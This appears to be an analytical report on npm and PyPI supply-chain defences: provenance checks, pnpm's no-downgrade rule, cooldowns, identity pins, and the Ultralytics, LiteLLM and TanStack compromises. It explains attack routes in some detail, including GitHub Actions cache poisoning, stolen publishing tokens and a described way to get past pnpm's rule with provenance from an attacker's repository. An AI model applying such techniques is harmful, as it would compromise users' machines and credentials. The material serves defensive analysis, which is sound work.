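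A project can also cause the problem without a backport. Releases of undici-types, the type definitions for the undici HTTP client, had provenance until July 22, 2024, when the same account published 6.19.3 without it. pnpm blocks that release and the next seven stable releases, including 7.0.0, the first of a new line. Provenance returned with 7.1.0, but this didn't help users of the older versions. Some releases of `@types/node`, the type definitions for Node.js itself, require undici-types 6.21.x, and pnpm blocks the only version that matches.

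The context was clearer for uuid, a library that generates unique identifiers. On April 29, 2026, its maintainers backported one security fix to three older release lines. They published 13.0.1 by hand, then 12.0.1 and 11.1.1 through their trusted publisher. pnpm blocks only 13.0.1. A person who saw the same fix arrive through the official workflow minutes later would probably conclude that 13.0.1 was legitimate, but the rule checks only earlier releases. Five days later the maintainers released the fix again as 13.0.2 through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepts that version.

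### How many installs fail

To measure how often the rule blocks installs, Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm 10.29.3 against the live npm registry on September 27, 2026, with the rule on and other settings at their defaults. The test requested the latest version of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and of 997 others drawn at random from the 10,000 most recently updated. Each run started without a lockfile, which records the exact versions a project installed before. Control runs without the rule showed which failures it had caused.

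The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases the requested package itself passed the rule, but pnpm refused one of its dependencies. Only 34 refused releases caused all 92 failures. Ten of these releases are backports, which caused 39 of the failures among recently updated packages and 14 of those among popular ones. semver 6.3.1 caused all 14. The popular packages that fail are all tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, including parts of Babel and ESLint.

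The percentages are uncertain because so few releases cause the failures. The 95% interval for popular packages is 0.0% to 4.5%, since the rate would be close to zero without semver 6.3.1. For recently updated packages, the interval is 4.1% to 11.7%, and a second sample drawn a week later had a failure rate of 9.2%. The recently updated group covers only two days of publishing, and over a quarter of its packages had no downloads in the past month. Its failure rate could be higher or lower than that of npm as a whole.

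Testing only the latest version of each package understates how often pnpm's rule blocks installs, because many users need older versions. When Santos-Grueiro instead requested each popular package's most-downloaded version, 27 installs failed, compared with 15 for the latest version on the same day. Starting without a lockfile overstates how often the rule blocks installs in existing projects on pnpm 10, which doesn't check versions already recorded in the lockfile. Newer versions of pnpm recheck the lockfile by default. A project that depends directly on dozens of packages is also more likely to meet at least one refusal than a test that installs a single package.

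pnpm has since changed the rule, with mixed results. Recent versions can fall back to an older version of a dependency if the newest fails the check. With pnpm 12.9.1 and its defaults, 15 popular and 58 recently updated installs failed, and 13 others succeeded with an older dependency. The fallback avoids an error, though the older version may lack a fix that the refused one contains.

pnpm 11.5 also added a rank above trusted publishing for staged releases, which a maintainer approves with a second factor. A project that tries staged publishing once must then stage every later release, or pnpm will refuse it. Of seven installs that failed only under the newer ranking, five followed such a one-off staged release. Seven is a small number, but any new top rank gives honest projects another way to fall short.

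### Exemptions and age cutoffs

Users who enable the rule often need exceptions. Kochan added a setting for exempting packages and versions in *pnpm 10.22*, one minor version after the rule appeared. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the rule enabled, and 37.1% of them exempt something. The most common exemption is for semver. It appears in 1,172 repositories, most of which exempt only version 6.3.1.

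Exempting an exact version from the rule is much safer than exempting the whole package. A user who exempted all of axios after pnpm refused the maintainers' 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attacker's 0.30.4. Even so, 290 repositories exempt whole packages.

aube, another package manager with the same rule, exempts some packages for everyone. According to aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, its built-in list has 12 entries, including semver, undici-types and `eslint-config-prettier`. The list gives package names without versions. Attackers took over `eslint-config-prettier` in 2025, and pnpm's rule flags all four malicious releases from that attack, while aube's default exemption would let all four past this check. The exemption is understandable, since the package had published inconsistently and users would otherwise hit errors. But it leaves a package that attackers have already chosen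 once without this protection.

aube's advice to users is stricter than its defaults. It recommends first looking for a version that still has its evidence. If there is none, the user should compare the release with its source tag and commit, inspect the archive for unexpected files or install scripts, and then exempt only that version. In other words, a provenance alert should lead to a content review. aube also warns that a company's registry mirror may have dropped the metadata, in which case nothing is wrong with the release.

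An age cutoff needs less work. Kochan's *pnpm 10.27* introduced a setting that skips the check for releases older than a chosen age. In the study, a 30-day cutoff prevented all failures among popular installs and reduced failures among recently updated packages from 77 to 19. The rule flags 17 malicious releases from past attacks, and 16 of them would still have been checked for as long as they were online. The cutoff works because the backports that break popular installs are all more than 600 days old, while registries usually remove malware quickly. It doesn't help when a backport is new, though, which is when a security fix is most urgent.

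The no-downgrade rule can be set to skip releases older than a cutoff age. Many projects also set a cooldown, which blocks releases younger than a set age. If the cutoff is no longer than the cooldown, the rule checks only packages exempt from the cooldown. Of 588 repositories that set both, 157 had a cutoff no longer than their cooldown.

### Which attacks the rule flags

To find out what the rule catches, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, with 41 such releases across 15 packages. The registries had deleted these releases, so the study rebuilt their records from advisories and postmortems and inserted them into the packages' histories. Two of the attacks were on PyPI, where pnpm doesn't operate, so the study applied the same logic to PyPI's attestations.

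| Attack | Strongest earlier evidence | Flagged by pnpm's rule | Flagged when comparing within one version line | Kept out by a one-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ultralytics (PyPI), 2024 | Attestation | 2 of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `@rspack/core`, 2024 | Provenance | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `eslint-config-prettier`, 2025 | Provenance | 4 of 4 | 2 | 0 |
| nx, 2025 | Provenance | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| axios, 2026 | Trusted publisher | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
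| Seven other attacks | None | 0 of 24 | 0 | 24 |
| All | | 17 of 41 | 14 | 36 |

The rule flags every malicious release of a package with earlier evidence and none of the others. This result follows partly from the study's assumption that malicious releases carried no evidence. For `@rspack/core` and `eslint-config-prettier`, the study inferred this from other facts about the attack. If any of those releases did carry evidence, 17 is too high. The assumption has separate support for nx, a build tool, because *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the attackers published without provenance.

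It also matters that the rule compares each release with more than the one before it, because attackers often publish several versions in a row. A rule that checked only the previous release would flag the first malicious version as a downgrade but miss the second, which would match the first. Such a rule would flag only 5 of the 41.

Santos-Grueiro also checked every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026, because the twelve well-documented attacks are not a representative sample. The advisories covered 1,654 packages that had a legitimate history before the attack. Only 289 of these (17.5%) had ever had provenance or a trusted publisher before then. The rule could not have helped the others, because they had no such evidence to lose.

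The 95% interval for that share is wide (6.5% to 43.9%) because the 1,654 packages come from only 33 separate incidents. A worm (malware that spreads by itself) can steal one maintainer's credentials and infect hundreds of packages that the same few projects publish in the same way. In the five largest waves, the share with earlier evidence ranged from 0.8% to 97.7%. Two waves supply about half of the 289 packages, and without them the overall share is 9.3%. The rule's value in the next large attack therefore depends heavily on whose credentials the attacker gets.

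Such evidence is even rarer among packages in general. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages across npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, and found an attestation on only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Attacked packages may have evidence more often because attackers prefer popular packages, which are more likely to have provenance. The figure for attacked packages also counts evidence in any earlier release, while this study counts only the latest one.

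A stricter rule might treat missing provenance as suspicious in any package. Schmid and colleagues list it as a warning sign, but they acknowledge that today it mostly reflects missing tools or low awareness. At current adoption rates, a package manager that refused every release without provenance would block most of the registry. pnpm's rule avoids this by comparing each package with its own past releases. As more projects adopt provenance, the rule should flag more attacks but also block more legitimate releases. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, about one in ten packages that had ever published a stable release with provenance later published one without it.

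The rule would have flagged at most 12.0% of all the malicious versions in the advisories, again assuming that the deleted versions had no evidence. The advisories include 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher. The rule flags none of these, and the 12 reconstructed attacks exclude this kind of attack by design, so the rule would do worse than 17 of 41 against attackers in general.

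### Comparing within one version line

Since backports cause most of the failures, the obvious fix is to compare a release only with earlier releases on its own line, as the pnpm user requested. When Santos-Grueiro tested this on the same data, failures fell from 16 to 2 in the popular group and from 76 to 31 in the other. The real improvement may be smaller, because pnpm reports only the first release it refuses in each install, and the same install may contain others it would refuse.

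The modified rule would accept three malicious releases: two of `eslint-config-prettier` and axios 0.30.4. The attacker's 0.30.4 and the maintainers' 0.30.3 came from the same account without provenance, so both have rank 0, and no adjustment of the ranking can accept one and refuse the other. pnpm's actual rule refuses 0.30.4 only by also refusing 0.30.3.

The attacker had changed the account's e-mail address, so a check that also compared addresses would flag both malicious axios releases. It would also raise 17 more alerts in 12 packages across the study's samples, which is tolerable. But an attacker who controls an account can leave the address unchanged or restore it before publishing, so this check would catch only careless attackers.

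### How an attacker could pass the rule

Of the 17 releases that the rule flags, attackers could have got 15 past it using only the access they are known to have had. pnpm checks whether evidence exists, not what it contains. Suppose an attacker steals an npm token for a package whose earlier releases had provenance but no trusted publisher. The attacker copies the code into their own GitHub repository, adds the malware and publishes from a workflow there, using the stolen token and turning provenance on. Sigstore issues a genuine certificate for the attacker's workflow. The new release has provenance, so it has rank 1, like the earlier ones, and pnpm installs it.

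This would have worked for 13 of the releases. The two axios releases needed a trusted publisher to match the earlier record, but the axios attacker controlled the lead maintainer's npm account and could have registered their own workflow. The remaining two are the PyPI releases.

The attackers could have done these things, but there is no sign that any of them tried. They had little reason to, since the rule is optional and a few thousand public repositories use it. The figure of 17 therefore describes attackers who took no account of the rule. If package managers turned it on by default, attackers would have a reason to get around it, and doing so would take little extra work.

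### Pinning the signing identity

The attacker's certificate would still name the wrong repository, so a check that compared names would catch the mismatch. This kind of check, called an identity pin, records who signed earlier releases and raises an alert when the signer changes. The simplest version compares the full signing identity.

Santos-Grueiro replayed this pin on the release histories of 165 npm and PyPI packages with at least two signed releases. It raised at least one alert for 125 of them, or 75.8%. Most alerts came only from a changed branch or tag. When the pin ignored the branch or tag, the share of packages with an alert fell to 13.9%. Nearly all of these identities came from GitHub Actions, so other build platforms might give different results.

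A middle option is to accept any tag but still compare branches. On PyPI, where about three quarters of the packages sign only from tags, this cut the share of packages with an alert from 83.7% to 14.0%. On npm, where more projects release from branches, the share dropped only from 67.1% to 48.1%. Some of those projects keep a separate branch for each maintenance line, so the branch name indicates where a backport should come from. Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and comparing branches only for projects with separate maintenance branches.

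The signing-identity pin caught none of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, because none had a signature in the reconstruction and a pin skips a release that has no identity to compare. Pins on the publishing account did little better, because the attackers used the maintainers' accounts. An identity pin is useful mainly alongside a rule that requires evidence to be present, such as pnpm's, which would stop a direct upload without provenance. The pin would then stop an upload with provenance from the attacker's repository.

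### Policies declared at the registry

Both kinds of rule use a project's past as a guide to its intentions. A project could instead declare its intentions to the registry, which could then reject any release that doesn't match them before users see it. Santos-Grueiro tested two such policies on the same releases, inferring from each package's history what its maintainers would have declared.

Under a *registered pipeline*, the registry accepts only releases with evidence from the project's own repository. This combines the presence test with a pin. Under a *per-line declaration*, a project can mark some version lines as manual, and the registry accepts uploads without evidence only on those lines. The table compares these two policies with pnpm's rule and its variants, assuming the registry enforced each policy from the package's first release with evidence.

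| Rule | Popular installs that fail | Recently updated installs that fail | Malicious releases refused, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| pnpm's rule with a 30-day age cutoff | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Comparison within one version line | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| Registered pipeline | 16 | 75 | 17 |
| Per-line declaration | 2 | 43 | 15 |

The number of failures could be somewhat higher for the last three, again because one refusal can hide another. We also don't know what the maintainers would have declared.

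On these numbers, a registered pipeline looks no better than pnpm's rule. It does better against attackers who adapt, because it rejects provenance from an unrelated repository, which pnpm's rule accepts. It also refuses a backport when the maintainers try to publish it, so they can still send it through the official workflow, as uuid eventually did. With pnpm's rule, users discover the problem later, when they install the package.

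Per-line declarations have the same problem as comparing releases within one line. If axios had declared that it published its 0.30 line manually, the registry would have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4. If it had not, the registry would have refused both the attacker's release and the maintainers' own manual releases on that line. But the project would have made that choice openly, so users could have seen which lines accepted releases without evidence.

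Parts of this already exist, such as the settings on npm and crates.io that refuse uploads made with a stored token. In the reconstructed attacks, such a setting would have stopped all 20 malicious releases for which the attacker held only a token, including releases of packages with no provenance, but none of the 21 that came from a taken-over account. Someone who controls the account can also edit the declaration, so Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries delay such changes and record them in a public log.

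Strict declarations can also hurt the people who make them. A browser standard called HTTP Public Key Pinning once let websites declare which cryptographic keys they would use. A site that later changed its keys could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome dropped the feature. Similarly, a software project that lost access to its registered workflow would need a way to recover, which an attacker might also try to use.

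### Waiting a day

Cooldowns would have blocked more of the malicious releases than any rule about evidence. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41, including all 24 from packages without earlier evidence. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so most were gone before a user with a cooldown could have installed them. pnpm's documentation suggests a shorter time, with registries removing most malicious releases within an hour. For about half of the 41, Santos-Grueiro knew only the latest possible removal time, so the true number blocked may be slightly higher.

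Attacks with detailed postmortems probably involve popular packages, which many people watch. In the wider set of npm advisories, 76% of malicious versions had an advisory within a day and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed the release, so a cooldown would probably block a larger share than these figures suggest.

pnpm's rule adds to a one-day cooldown only when a malicious release survives the day and also has weaker evidence than an earlier one. This was true of five releases, four of `eslint-config-prettier` and one of `@rspack/core`. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40 of the 41, and nobody knows when the registry removed the last one.

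A cooldown, however, examines neither the code nor its provenance. It only gives scanners, researchers and early victims time to find the problem, and the registry time to act. In the axios attack, automated scanners raised alerts without waiting for anyone to install the release, so a cooldown doesn't depend on other users installing it first. The registry must still remove the release, though. Cline deprecated its malicious version 2.3.0 but left it available, so anyone who requested that exact version could still have installed it after a one-day cooldown. Malware that nobody notices for months would outlast any practical cooldown. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user exempts them.

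Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default. If no version old enough fits the request, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. But if the user sets the cooldown explicitly, even to one day, pnpm reports an error instead.

GitHub's Dependabot has offered cooldowns since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Where they could determine the reason, it was nearly always security, and a warning from an automated checker had often prompted the change. Almost all repositories that kept a cooldown set one general delay, most commonly seven days, and few used the separate delays Dependabot allows for major, minor and patch releases.

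## Ultralytics and LiteLLM: PyPI attacks with and without attestations

PyPI, the Python registry, began hosting attestations in November 2024. A few weeks later, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. The first two came through the project's own release workflow, and the attacker uploaded the last two directly with a stolen token. The two pairs are close to a natural experiment because they affected the same package and users only days apart. The comparison is imperfect because the malicious code changed and people were already on alert when the second pair appeared.

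### Four malicious releases in four days

On December 4, someone opened a pull request (a proposed change) that made one of Ultralytics's GitHub workflows run the attacker's commands. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) shows that Adnan Khan, who later found Cline's vulnerability, had reported this weakness in August. The project fixed it the same day and reintroduced it ten days later. The attacker stole the workflow's secrets and planted altered files in the build cache. The release workflow then built the package from clean source code, but the altered cache added code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner.

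Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, attributes the 8.3.41 build to a project bot that the attacker presumably controlled. The attacker had also removed a condition that allowed only Glenn Jocher, Ultralytics's founder, to start a release. Jocher himself started the 8.3.42 build the next day, intended as a safe replacement. But the maintainers had not yet located the compromise, and the security company ReversingLabs found the same malicious code in the new version.

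A clean version, 8.3.43, followed later that day. But the stolen secrets included an old PyPI token, which Ultralytics no longer needed after moving to trusted publishing but had never revoked. On December 7, the attacker used the token to upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

| | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to PyPI | The project's release workflow | Direct upload with the old token |
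| Attestation | Valid, from the expected repository | None |
| Matching activity in the repository | Yes | None |
| Malicious code | In two existing files, but absent from the source code | In the file that runs when a program imports the package |
| Time online | 12 hours 24 minutes; 1 hour | 8 hours 27 minutes; 7 hours 42 minutes |

Nesbitt (2026) writes in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* that the first pair of versions also used a stored token. The attestations contradict this by showing that both came from the project's trusted publisher.

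### How the records narrowed the search

When a malicious release appears, investigators need to know whether the attacker stole a publishing credential, changed the source code or interfered with the build. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that Sigstore's public log and the attestations for Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 showed that the project's GitHub workflow had published both releases. This ruled out a direct upload with a token, so the malicious code must have been in the repository or entered during the build.

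Users had already noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, which suggested that the malicious code had been added during the build. Khan then identified the poisoned cache. PyPI's attestations supported this explanation with "a signed timestamp and exact source reference", according to William Woodruff, whose employer, Trail of Bits, helped build them (quoted in Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). Investigators could use these to compare the package with the exact commit it supposedly came from and to match its release time to other activity in the repository.

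The attestations alone could not have identified the cache, because they don't list the files a build restores from it. The attacker had also deleted the script and branches used in the attack. GitGuardian, a company that scans public GitHub commits for leaked secrets, recovered a copy of the script from its own data. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* confirms Woodruff's suspicion that the attacker had reused Khan's published demonstration of cache poisoning.

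Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so they must have bypassed the workflow. The missing records didn't reveal which credential the attacker had used. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) treats both a stolen token and a takeover of Jocher's PyPI account as possible. PyPI, whose staff can also see the registry's internal logs, attributed the uploads to the unrevoked token.

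In its security advisory, Ultralytics misread the evidence, describing a sophisticated attack that "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that the attacker had bypassed nothing, since the project's workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. A valid attestation on a malicious package points to a problem in the project's own source or build. If the maintainers had drawn that conclusion from 8.3.41, they would have had reason not to build its replacement in the same workflow.

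### Refusing a release or reconstructing an attack

A package manager can check provenance before installation and refuse a suspicious release, and investigators can use it after an attack to work out what happened. The Ultralytics attack is good evidence that provenance helps investigators, since they used the records for both pairs of releases, but it is only indirect evidence that checks before installation work.

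A provenance check before installation would have accepted Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, because both came from the expected repository and workflow with valid signatures. A stricter check of who started each build might have flagged the bot that started the 8.3.41 build, but not Jocher's own release of 8.3.42.

The same check could have blocked 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, and Santos-Grueiro's replay of pnpm's rule flags both. But nothing blocked them at the time. PyPI accepted the uploads because it lets projects use tokens alongside trusted publishing. PyPI's analysis said tools might in future check for missing provenance at installation. Such a check would also have had only a few weeks of attestations to compare against. According to Gooding, 9% of the most-downloaded PyPI packages then had attestations for their latest release.

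An investigation also can't help users who install a release in its first minutes. Version 8.3.45 sent the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and tokens, to a web service. Schulz and colleagues examined the service that received this data from Linux machines. The first request arrived 51 seconds after the upload, and the service reached its limit of 100 stored requests 43 seconds later. Some of these requests may have been the attacker's own tests. More than two hours later, Khan announced that both new versions were malicious, and PyPI kept offering them for another six hours.

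Revoking the old token would have prevented the second pair of releases without users having to check anything. After the attack, PyPI began discussing whether to revoke tokens that go unused while a project releases through trusted publishing. Gooding (2024) explains in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* that this is difficult because some projects still need tokens for platforms that don't support trusted publishing.

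### LiteLLM and Telnyx had no attestations to lose

The two packages attacked in March 2026, LiteLLM and Telnyx, had no such history. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use many AI models through one interface, and Telnyx is a library for a communications service. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on March 24, followed by Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 on March 27. It links both attacks to a campaign that began on March 19 with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that projects run during their builds. The compromised scanner exposed publishing tokens, which the attackers used to upload malware that stole more credentials.

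According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), both projects adopted trusted publishing only after the attacks. Attestations on PyPI come with trusted publishing, so neither project's earlier releases had them, and it was normal that the malicious releases didn't either. Most projects were in the same position. Of the roughly 56,000 repositories Nesbitt found using the standard GitHub action for publishing to PyPI, only about 22% had moved to trusted publishing by May 2026.

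LiteLLM's repository contained a weaker clue. FutureSearch, a company whose software depended on LiteLLM, noticed that GitHub had a tag for 1.82.6 but none for 1.82.8. A missing tag suggests a compromised release only if the project consistently tags releases before publishing them, and an attacker who can write to the repository can add the expected tag.

LiteLLM also had no attestations to help it check whether earlier releases were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes a manual review of the last 20 versions, which another company, Veria Labs, reviewed independently. Neither company found signs of compromise. Attestations could have shown at once which of these versions had come through the official workflow, but the contents would still have needed checking, as Ultralytics 8.3.41 shows.

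### How people noticed the malware

People noticed the malware in both Ultralytics 8.3.41 and LiteLLM 1.82.8 because it overloaded the computers it ran on. The Ultralytics malware was meant to mine cryptocurrency, which uses a lot of processing power. Less than three hours after 8.3.41 appeared, a user reported that Google Colab, a service for running Python code, had blocked their account for mining. Others later reported 100% processor use.

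The LiteLLM malware was meant to steal credentials quietly, but it had a bug. Version 1.82.8 included a file that ran whenever Python started. That file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on. FutureSearch's timeline shows how quickly this exposed the attack:

- At 10:52 UTC, the attacker uploaded 1.82.8.
- At 10:58, a developer's code editor downloaded it as a dependency of another tool.
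- At 11:09, the developer had to force a reboot after about 11,000 processes had started.
- At 11:13, they began investigating with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At first they suspected that Claude Code itself had got stuck in a loop.
- At 11:40, they found the malicious file in LiteLLM.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this bug (InfoQ, 2026). He seems right about this route of discovery, though a scanner might still have caught the malware.

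Comparing files was more reliable in the Ultralytics case because it didn't depend on the malware having noticeable effects. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* credits a user called metrizable with finding the malicious code by comparing the PyPI package with the GitHub repository. The public report came almost nine hours after the release. ReversingLabs later showed that comparing 8.3.41 with 8.3.40 also reveals the two altered files. Comparing 8.3.42 with 8.3.41 would not have revealed the malicious code, since both versions contained it, but comparing either package with its source commit would have.

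Neither incident was first discovered through a missing attestation. As described above, a missing attestation could not have alerted anyone to Ultralytics 8.3.41 or the LiteLLM attack. It might have alerted someone to Ultralytics 8.3.45, but Snyk's timeline gives only the time of Khan's warning, not what prompted it.

### Exposure times and PyPI's advice

PyPI published response times for the 2026 attacks, which the table compares with the first Ultralytics release.

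| Attack | From upload to first report | From upload to removal or quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 2 hours 55 minutes, to Google Colab | 12 hours 24 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes, to PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes, to PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |

LiteLLM reports a much shorter exposure, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and FutureSearch did not identify the malware until an hour after the first malicious version appeared.

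Changes at PyPI probably contributed to the faster response in 2026. In December 2024, PyPI was still developing a way to quarantine a release during an investigation. By March 2026, users could report malware directly to the registry, and 13 did so for LiteLLM. They could still do this when the project's own channels stopped working. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue about the attack and that hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. For Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered a quarantine, although the delay after the first report was longer than for LiteLLM.

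People and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the short period they were available. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40% to 50% of installs during the attack fetched the newest version instead of a pinned one.

PyPI therefore advises developers to use a lockfile with each package's hash, so an install cannot silently pick up a new release. It also recommends a cooldown, such as three days. All eight malicious releases in these incidents were gone within 13 hours, so a strict one-day cooldown would have kept them out.

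PyPI mainly advises maintainers to secure their release workflows and replace stored tokens with trusted publishing. It adds that attestations let users notice when a release has not come through the usual workflow, though it expects this to prompt more scrutiny and doesn't describe rejecting the release automatically. It also suggests requiring a maintainer's approval before the workflow can publish. That could have stopped the bot's release of Ultralytics 8.3.41, but Jocher would presumably have approved 8.3.42.

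LiteLLM followed much of this advice. Its *Security Update* (2026) describes a new release pipeline, with isolated environments and stronger security checks, that produced its first clean version on March 30. On October 21, however, the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

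## TanStack, May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, five months before LiteLLM's October release, an attacker used TanStack's release workflow to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, in two batches about six minutes apart. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of the packages, `@tanstack/react-router`, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026).

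The malicious versions had valid provenance from TanStack's usual repository, workflow and branch. pnpm's no-downgrade rule would have accepted them, because their evidence was as strong as before. An identity pin would have accepted them too, because the signer hadn't changed.

### How an outsider's code reached the release job

Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a postmortem the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it in full. The attack began in a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would increase the size of TanStack's packages. GitHub can run an outsider's proposal with few privileges, after a maintainer approves a newcomer's first run. But this workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips the approval and runs in the project's own context. The trigger is safe for tasks such as adding labels, but TanStack's workflow also built the proposed code,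 so it ran whatever the outsider had written.

The workflow's author had seen the danger and tried to keep the job's permissions read-only. But those permissions don't control the build cache, which this workflow shared with the release workflow. The attack then went as follows, in UTC:

1. At 10:49, the attacker opened a pull request that claimed to simplify a build. TanStack's ordinary tests waited for an approval that never came, but the measuring workflow started at once.
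2. At 11:29, the workflow saved dependency files that the attacker's code had altered to the shared cache.
3. At 11:31, the attacker replaced the proposal with a copy of the main branch, so that it showed no changed files, and closed it.
4. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files.
5. The attacker's code, now running inside the release job, took the job's identity token from memory and uploaded packages to npm itself. The second batch came from another run, which a second harmless merge had started.

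Reviewing the merged changes more carefully would not have helped, because both were legitimate. Nobody merged the attacker's change or had to approve it. It added a file of about 30,000 lines, which a reader would probably have questioned, but the file was visible in the pull request for only 20 minutes.

The malicious commit listed `claude` as its author, with an invented e-mail address. Git accepts any author name the committer enters, so an AI agent's name in the author field is no evidence that the agent wrote the commit.

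One compromised run could affect so many packages because a compromised workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026).

### What the attestation claimed

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reproduces the provenance of one malicious package. Its claims were true, but none of them justified trusting the package:

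| Claim | True? | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The repository was `TanStack/router` | Yes | That all the code in the package came from there |
| The workflow was `release.yml` on `main` | Yes | That the steps in that file produced the package |
| The job ran on a machine hosted by GitHub | Yes | That only TanStack's code ran on it |
| The package came from a particular run, which the attestation linked to | Yes | That the run had succeeded |

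The tests failed in both runs, so TanStack's workflow skipped its publishing step, and the malware uploaded its own archives. It was therefore wrong to conclude that the workflow had built these packages from the source code on `main`. The postmortem says that the publishing workflow "itself was not compromised". GitHub's official advisory, *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), states more precisely that nobody had modified the workflow. The attacker's code still controlled what happened when the workflow ran.

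SLSA describes the attestations as accurate records of what the build platform observed. This needs qualifying, because at Build Level 2 the build environment helps produce the provenance. Kurmi found that the malware could write its own provenance statement and use the workflow's identity token to get a signing certificate. The identity in that certificate came from GitHub's token, and the attacker could not change it. The attacker controlled the code that wrote the statement but had no reason to lie in it, since the true details made the packages look normal.

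Snyk recommends that projects bind their trusted publisher to one workflow and branch. This could stop a release from an unusual branch, such as the one in the Red Hat attack a month later. It would not have stopped the TanStack releases, which came from the right workflow on the right branch.

Seventeen months before the TanStack attack, the malicious Ultralytics 8.3.41 release on PyPI had a valid attestation from the project's own workflow. This contradicts another Snyk claim, that no earlier supply-chain attack had produced malicious packages with provenance indistinguishable from that of legitimate ones. TanStack may have been the first such case on npm.

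### Did the attack defeat SLSA Build Level 3?

Kurmi, Snyk and Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* all describe the malicious packages as having valid Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and TanStack's builds lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires.

SLSA is right about this. The provenance that Kurmi reproduces doesn't state a level, and the "v1" in its type is the version of the format. A verifier has to work out the level from the build platform named in the attestation and from what that platform guarantees. Level 3 forbids three things that happened at TanStack:

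- One build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. TanStack's measuring workflow did this to its release workflow.
- A build must not have access to the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The malware got the equivalent by taking the workflow's identity token.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one. The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours and then ran in the release job.

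However, SLSA's reply is less reassuring than it sounds. SLSA defines Level 3 by what a platform must prevent, so a platform on which cache poisoning succeeds does not meet it, and no attack of this kind could count as a defeat of Level 3. It matters more to users whether the platforms that advertise Level 3 actually isolate their builds.

According to SLSA, a project on GitHub reaches Level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own. This moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. But the attacker's files could still have reached the shared workflow if it had restored dependencies from the repository's cache.

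### What real isolation would have changed

SLSA's main claim holds. A builder that met all three requirements would have stopped the attack at step 4 by preventing the release job from loading files that another workflow had altered.

Isolation would have helped less if the malicious code had entered the release build legitimately, such as through a compromised dependency. The code could not have signed its own archive, but it could have altered the build's output files. The platform would then have signed the result, and the provenance would have been valid at Level 3. At TanStack, the failed tests would have blocked such a release, but Linsley concedes that a more careful attacker could have kept the tests passing. Level 3 also does not protect against malicious source code that a maintainer has merged.

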